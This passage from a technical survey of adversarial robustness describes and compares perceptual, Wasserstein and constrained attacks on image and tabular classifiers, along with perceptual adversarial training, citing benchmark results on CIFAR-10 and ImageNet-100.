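In the example, suppose the budget is 0.5 and the perturbation is (−0.3, 0.3), whose distance is 0.671. Bisection shrinks it to about (−0.224, 0.224), where the margin is −0.57. One round of Newton's method gives about (−0.276, 0.205), which is also within the budget and has a margin of −0.65. Newton's method reaches a lower margin because it mostly shrinks the coordinate that the distance counts double.

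### The Lagrangian attack

The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) maximises

L(x + δ) − λ max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε),

where L is the margin loss. The second term is zero within the budget and grows with the excess outside it. The attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a little noise, with λ = 0.01.
2. Take a series of gradient steps on the objective. Each step has a set perceptual size, which shrinks from ε to ε/10 over the series.
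3. If the result is outside the budget, multiply λ by 10.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until five rounds are complete, continuing from the previous result each time.
5. If the perturbation is still outside the budget, project it once.

In the running example with the same altered distance, the margin can fall by at most √13, or about 3.6, per unit of distance. If λ is below that rate, a larger perturbation always improves the objective, so the rounds at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 end outside the budget. At 10, the best perturbation lies exactly on the edge of the budget. Any λ above that rate has the same solution, so multiplying λ by ten each round is precise enough. The gradient steps can still jump back and forth across the edge, so the attack ends with a projection.

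### How the two attacks compare

Laidlaw and colleagues attacked perceptually trained classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table also shows how often people said that the original and perturbed images were different. They said that 4.1% of identical pairs were different.

| LPIPS budget | PPGD success | PPGD noticed | LPA success | LPA noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.9% | 7% | 76.5% | 14% |
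| 0.5 | 68.6% | 9% | 98.4% | 27% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 25% | 100% | 45% |

LPA succeeds more often at every budget, but people also notice its perturbations more. PPGD at a budget of 1 and LPA at 0.5 are about equally visible, and their success rates differ by less than seven points. Some of LPA's advantage therefore seems to come from changes whose visibility AlexNet underestimates.

PPGD and LPA need a similar number of forward and backward passes, so computation doesn't explain the difference. With 40 steps for PPGD, 40 steps per round for LPA, and three Newton rounds for each projection, the published formulas give about 1,040 passes for PPGD and 1,010 for LPA. These counts are only a rough guide to running time, because a pass through AlexNet doesn't take the same time as a pass through the classifier.

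The choice of projection matters a lot. The table shows the accuracy of one perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Network that computes LPIPS | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| PPGD | the classifier itself | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| LPA | the classifier itself | 39.6% | 53.8% |

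Newton's method strengthens both attacks when AlexNet measures the distance and weakens both when the classifier measures it. LPA projects only at the end, but that projection still changes its result by 14 points in the last row. When the classifier measures the distance, LPA is stronger than PPGD under bisection but weaker under Newton's method. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks. *MultiRobustBench*, a public ranking by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), counts an image as robust to LPIPS perturbations only if both attacks fail on it.

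### A general constrained solver

Other fields use general-purpose solvers for problems with awkward constraints. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adapts one such solver, PyGRANSO, to adversarial attacks. The adapted method, PyGRANSO with constraint folding (PWCF), requires no projection formula and accepts almost any distance that an automatic differentiation package can handle.

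At each iteration, PyGRANSO estimates curvature from earlier gradients and chooses a direction that should lower

μ · objective + total constraint violation.

If that direction would reduce the violation too little, the solver lowers μ and computes a new direction. Lowering μ has the same effect as raising λ. A line search then sets the step length.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with an upper and a lower limit. The resulting 6,144 constraints slow the solver down. Constraint folding combines them into one by taking the L2 norm of their violations. If one pixel value is 1.03 and another is −0.04, the violations are 0.03 and 0.04, and the folded constraint equals 0.05. The folded constraint is zero only if every pixel value is in range.

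PWCF also stops counting increases in the margin loss above 0.01, because any positive value already means the input is misclassified. Without this cap, the loss could keep growing and outweigh the constraints for many iterations. PWCF starts with ten short runs from random points and completes only the most promising one, to avoid poor local optima.

PGD normally stops after a fixed number of steps. PWCF instead stops when its result passes two checks, or when it reaches an iteration limit:

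- **Feasibility:** the total constraint violation is below a tolerance, usually 0.01.
- **Stationarity:** no small move appears to improve the result. A single gradient can't show this at a kink. The slope of |t|, for example, is −1 on one side of its minimum and +1 on the other, and is never close to zero nearby. PyGRANSO therefore looks for a weighted combination of recent gradients that nearly cancels out.

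If a run reaches the iteration limit, the evaluator can use these two measurements to judge whether it needs more time. They don't prove that the attack found the worst perturbation, since a poor local maximum also passes both checks. The feasibility tolerance is also fairly loose for some budgets. Under an L∞ budget of 0.03, a violation of 0.01 would let one pixel value exceed the limit by a third.

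### What PWCF finds, and at what cost

Liang and colleagues ran PWCF and the perceptual attacks on all 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images, with a perceptually trained network and an LPIPS budget of 0.5. They counted an attack as successful only if the perturbation was within the budget. Laidlaw and colleagues designed Fast-LPA, a shortened version of LPA, for training.

| Attack | Outside budget, margin loss | Success, margin loss | Outside budget, cross-entropy | Success, cross-entropy |
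|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% | 73.8% | 3.5% |
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% | 5.4% | 25.5% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% |
| PWCF | 0% | 100% | 0.6% | 93.6% |

PWCF did best with both losses, but LPA was only three points behind with the margin loss. PPGD's rate of 38.5% is 30 points below the one Laidlaw and colleagues reported at the same budget, which again suggests that the projected attack is sensitive to its settings. Liang and colleagues also estimated the smallest successful LPIPS distance for 85 images. It was far below 0.5 every time, so a budget of 0.5 is too large to separate strong attacks or to measure how robust a model is.

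On standard norms, PWCF adds little to Auto-PGD. The table shows robust accuracy when each attack uses both cross-entropy and the margin loss.

| Dataset and budget | Auto-PGD | PWCF | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 0.03 | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, L2, 4.7 | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, L∞, 0.016 | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

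Adding PWCF lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and PWCF takes about ten times as long as Auto-PGD. Its advantage is clearer on the minimum-norm problem with L1, where its median distance on CIFAR-10 was 7.29, against 10.50 for FAB. The two methods were close for L2 and L∞. PWCF was also faster than FAB on average, except for L∞ on CIFAR-10.

Published results cast doubt on the claim in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓ_p Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) that PWCF needs little or no tuning. With cross-entropy and an L∞ budget of 0.03, the same CIFAR-10 network had 73.6% accuracy under PWCF in 2022 and 88.7% in 2023, which is only two points below its accuracy without an attack. The later version capped cross-entropy at a lower value and handled the pixel range differently. Liang and colleagues recommend PWCF for careful evaluation but not for training.

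### Different solvers find different perturbations

Two attacks with the same loss and budget can return very different perturbations. Liang and colleagues measured this with the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂. If k coordinates change equally and the rest stay the same, the ratio is √k, so it is 1 for a single changed value and about 55 for a uniform change to a whole CIFAR-10 image.

On 500 ImageNet-100 images, PWCF's ratios varied more than Auto-PGD's or FAB's for the same norm. Changing the loss also shifted the ratios, especially for PWCF. The paper's explanation is that common budgets are well above the size of the smallest successful perturbation for many images, so the allowed set contains large misclassified regions, and each solver tends to enter them in a different place. PWCF's cap on the loss probably adds to the variation, because it gives all clear errors the same loss.

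This supports combining attacks in an evaluation, as AutoAttack does. Liang and colleagues also conclude that training against one solver may protect a model only against the patterns that solver produces.

### Moving brightness between pixels

Wasserstein distance treats an image as piles of brightness and measures the least work needed to turn one arrangement into another. Moving 10% of the total brightness by one pixel takes 0.1 units of work. Shifting an edge slightly produces a small Wasserstein distance, though it can change some pixel values a great deal.

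To project onto a Wasserstein budget, the attacker must find a transport plan, which lists how much brightness moves from each pixel to every other. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, the plan has more than a million entries. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, made this manageable by approximating the projection. They added a term that favours spread-out plans, which let them solve the problem by repeated rescaling, and they allowed brightness to move only within a small window around each pixel. PGD with this projection reduced a normally trained CIFAR-10 network to 3% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Adversarial training raised that accuracy to 76%.

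Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, developed an exact projection and a Frank-Wolfe attack that needs no projection. At a budget of 0.005, their attacks reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4%, while the attack with the approximate projection left it at 65.6%. An inexact projection can therefore make a model look robust, as can a weak loss or too few steps.

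### Rules for tabular data

In a table of loan applications, a small change can produce an impossible record. The number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, some fields take only whole numbers, and the monthly payment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the term. A norm budget can still limit the size of the change, but few inputs within it are valid.

In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), Simonetto and colleagues turn each domain rule into a penalty. The rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and c = ab becomes |c − ab|. Their attack includes these penalties in the loss and still projects onto the norm budget after each step. Their *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) adds automatic step sizes and a repair step that recalculates fields that depend on others.

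Repairs and projection can conflict. Suppose that c must equal ab, that a = 5, b = 2 and c = 10, and that each value may change by at most 0.15. Raising a by 0.1 is allowed, but the repair then raises c by 0.2, which exceeds the budget. Clipping c to 10.15 breaks the rule c = ab again. The attack therefore needs a smaller change to a or a different direction.

Gradients also give little help with features that are whole numbers or categories. The 2024 attack therefore tries the gradient method first and uses a slower evolutionary search on the inputs where that fails. Across five model types and four datasets, the combination did better than every earlier attack in 17 of 20 cases, and it ran up to five times as fast as the search alone.

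### Perceptual adversarial training

Models trained against one kind of perturbation usually remain vulnerable to others. Laidlaw and colleagues hoped to avoid this by training against LPIPS perturbations, which should cover many kinds at once. LPA takes too long to run at every weight update, so they used Fast-LPA, which makes a single series of steps while λ rises from 1 to 10 and omits the final projection.

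Fast-LPA with ten steps and the classifier's own LPIPS distance takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for PGD. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and about five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if the L∞, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks all fail on it.

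| Training | Unperturbed | L∞ | Spatial | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| The worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

Perceptual training with the classifier's own distance roughly matched training on the worst of the four attacks, but took a quarter of the time and used none of those attacks. Perceptual training was less accurate under L∞ attacks than L∞ training, and with AlexNet's distance it also lost much of its accuracy on unperturbed images. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under five attacks together was 32.5% with perceptual training, 12.3% with L2 training and 0.5% with L∞ training.

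Liang and colleagues dispute that this is real generalisation. They report that perceptually trained and L2-trained networks both fall to 0% accuracy under an L1 attack with a budget of 1,200. But the smallest L1 perturbation they found that fooled a perceptually trained network had a median size of about 390, so a budget three times as large would defeat almost any network of this kind. They also describe the two kinds of training as similar under the other attacks. This is true for L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, but perceptual training with AlexNet's distance was 16 points better under spatial attacks and almost ten points better under recolouring.

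### Does the Lagrangian form itself help?

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that the benefit comes from the Lagrangian form and not from LPIPS. Their attack maximises

L(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂,

with no budget at all. During each attack, λ rises tenfold and the step size falls tenfold, on the same schedule for every image. They report that average accuracy under unseen attacks was 5.9% higher than that of the leading methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% higher on ImageNet-100.

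Their theoretical argument uses the envelope theorem. If L*(ε) is the highest loss within an L2 budget of ε, and λ is the corresponding multiplier, then the slope of L* at ε is λ. An unfamiliar attack whose perturbation is longer by Δε can therefore raise the loss by at most about λΔε.

This argument holds only if some solution is optimal for both the penalised and the fixed-budget problem, and such a solution may not exist for a network with a duality gap. The argument also covers only perturbations with a small L2 norm, while the L2 norm of a spatial shift or a recolouring can be very large.

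The gains might also come from how the Lagrangian attack varies the length of its perturbations. PGD's perturbations all had about the same L2 length, but the Lagrangian attack's were longer for images that the model correctly classified with more confidence, and close to zero for images it confidently misclassified. A projection-based attack could do the same with a separate budget for each image. Azizmalayeri and Rohban see their method as a generalisation of such approaches.

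Leaving out the projection may also help by making the training perturbations larger. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the missing projection to Fast-LPA, accuracy under all four CIFAR-10 attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without projection at a smaller budget, 0.4 instead of 0.5, gave 4.9%. They concluded that the larger perturbations were the main reason leaving out the projection had helped.

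To control for perturbation size, Azizmalayeri and Rohban adjusted the methods to have similar accuracy on unperturbed images. This control is sensible but may be too loose. In the projection experiment, accuracy on unperturbed images differed by only 1.5 points, while mean accuracy under unseen attacks differed by 4.2 points, about as large as the gains they report.

MultiRobustBench tests generalisation more broadly, with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. It scores a model under each attack by dividing the model's accuracy by that of a small network trained on that attack alone. Of the 16 CIFAR-10 models that Dai and colleagues tested, two trained with Fast-LPA had the best worst-case scores, but these were only 3.3% and 3.0%. Both had an advantage because the test includes LPIPS attacks. A model trained on L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations with extra data had the best average score,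 67.8%. Every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack.
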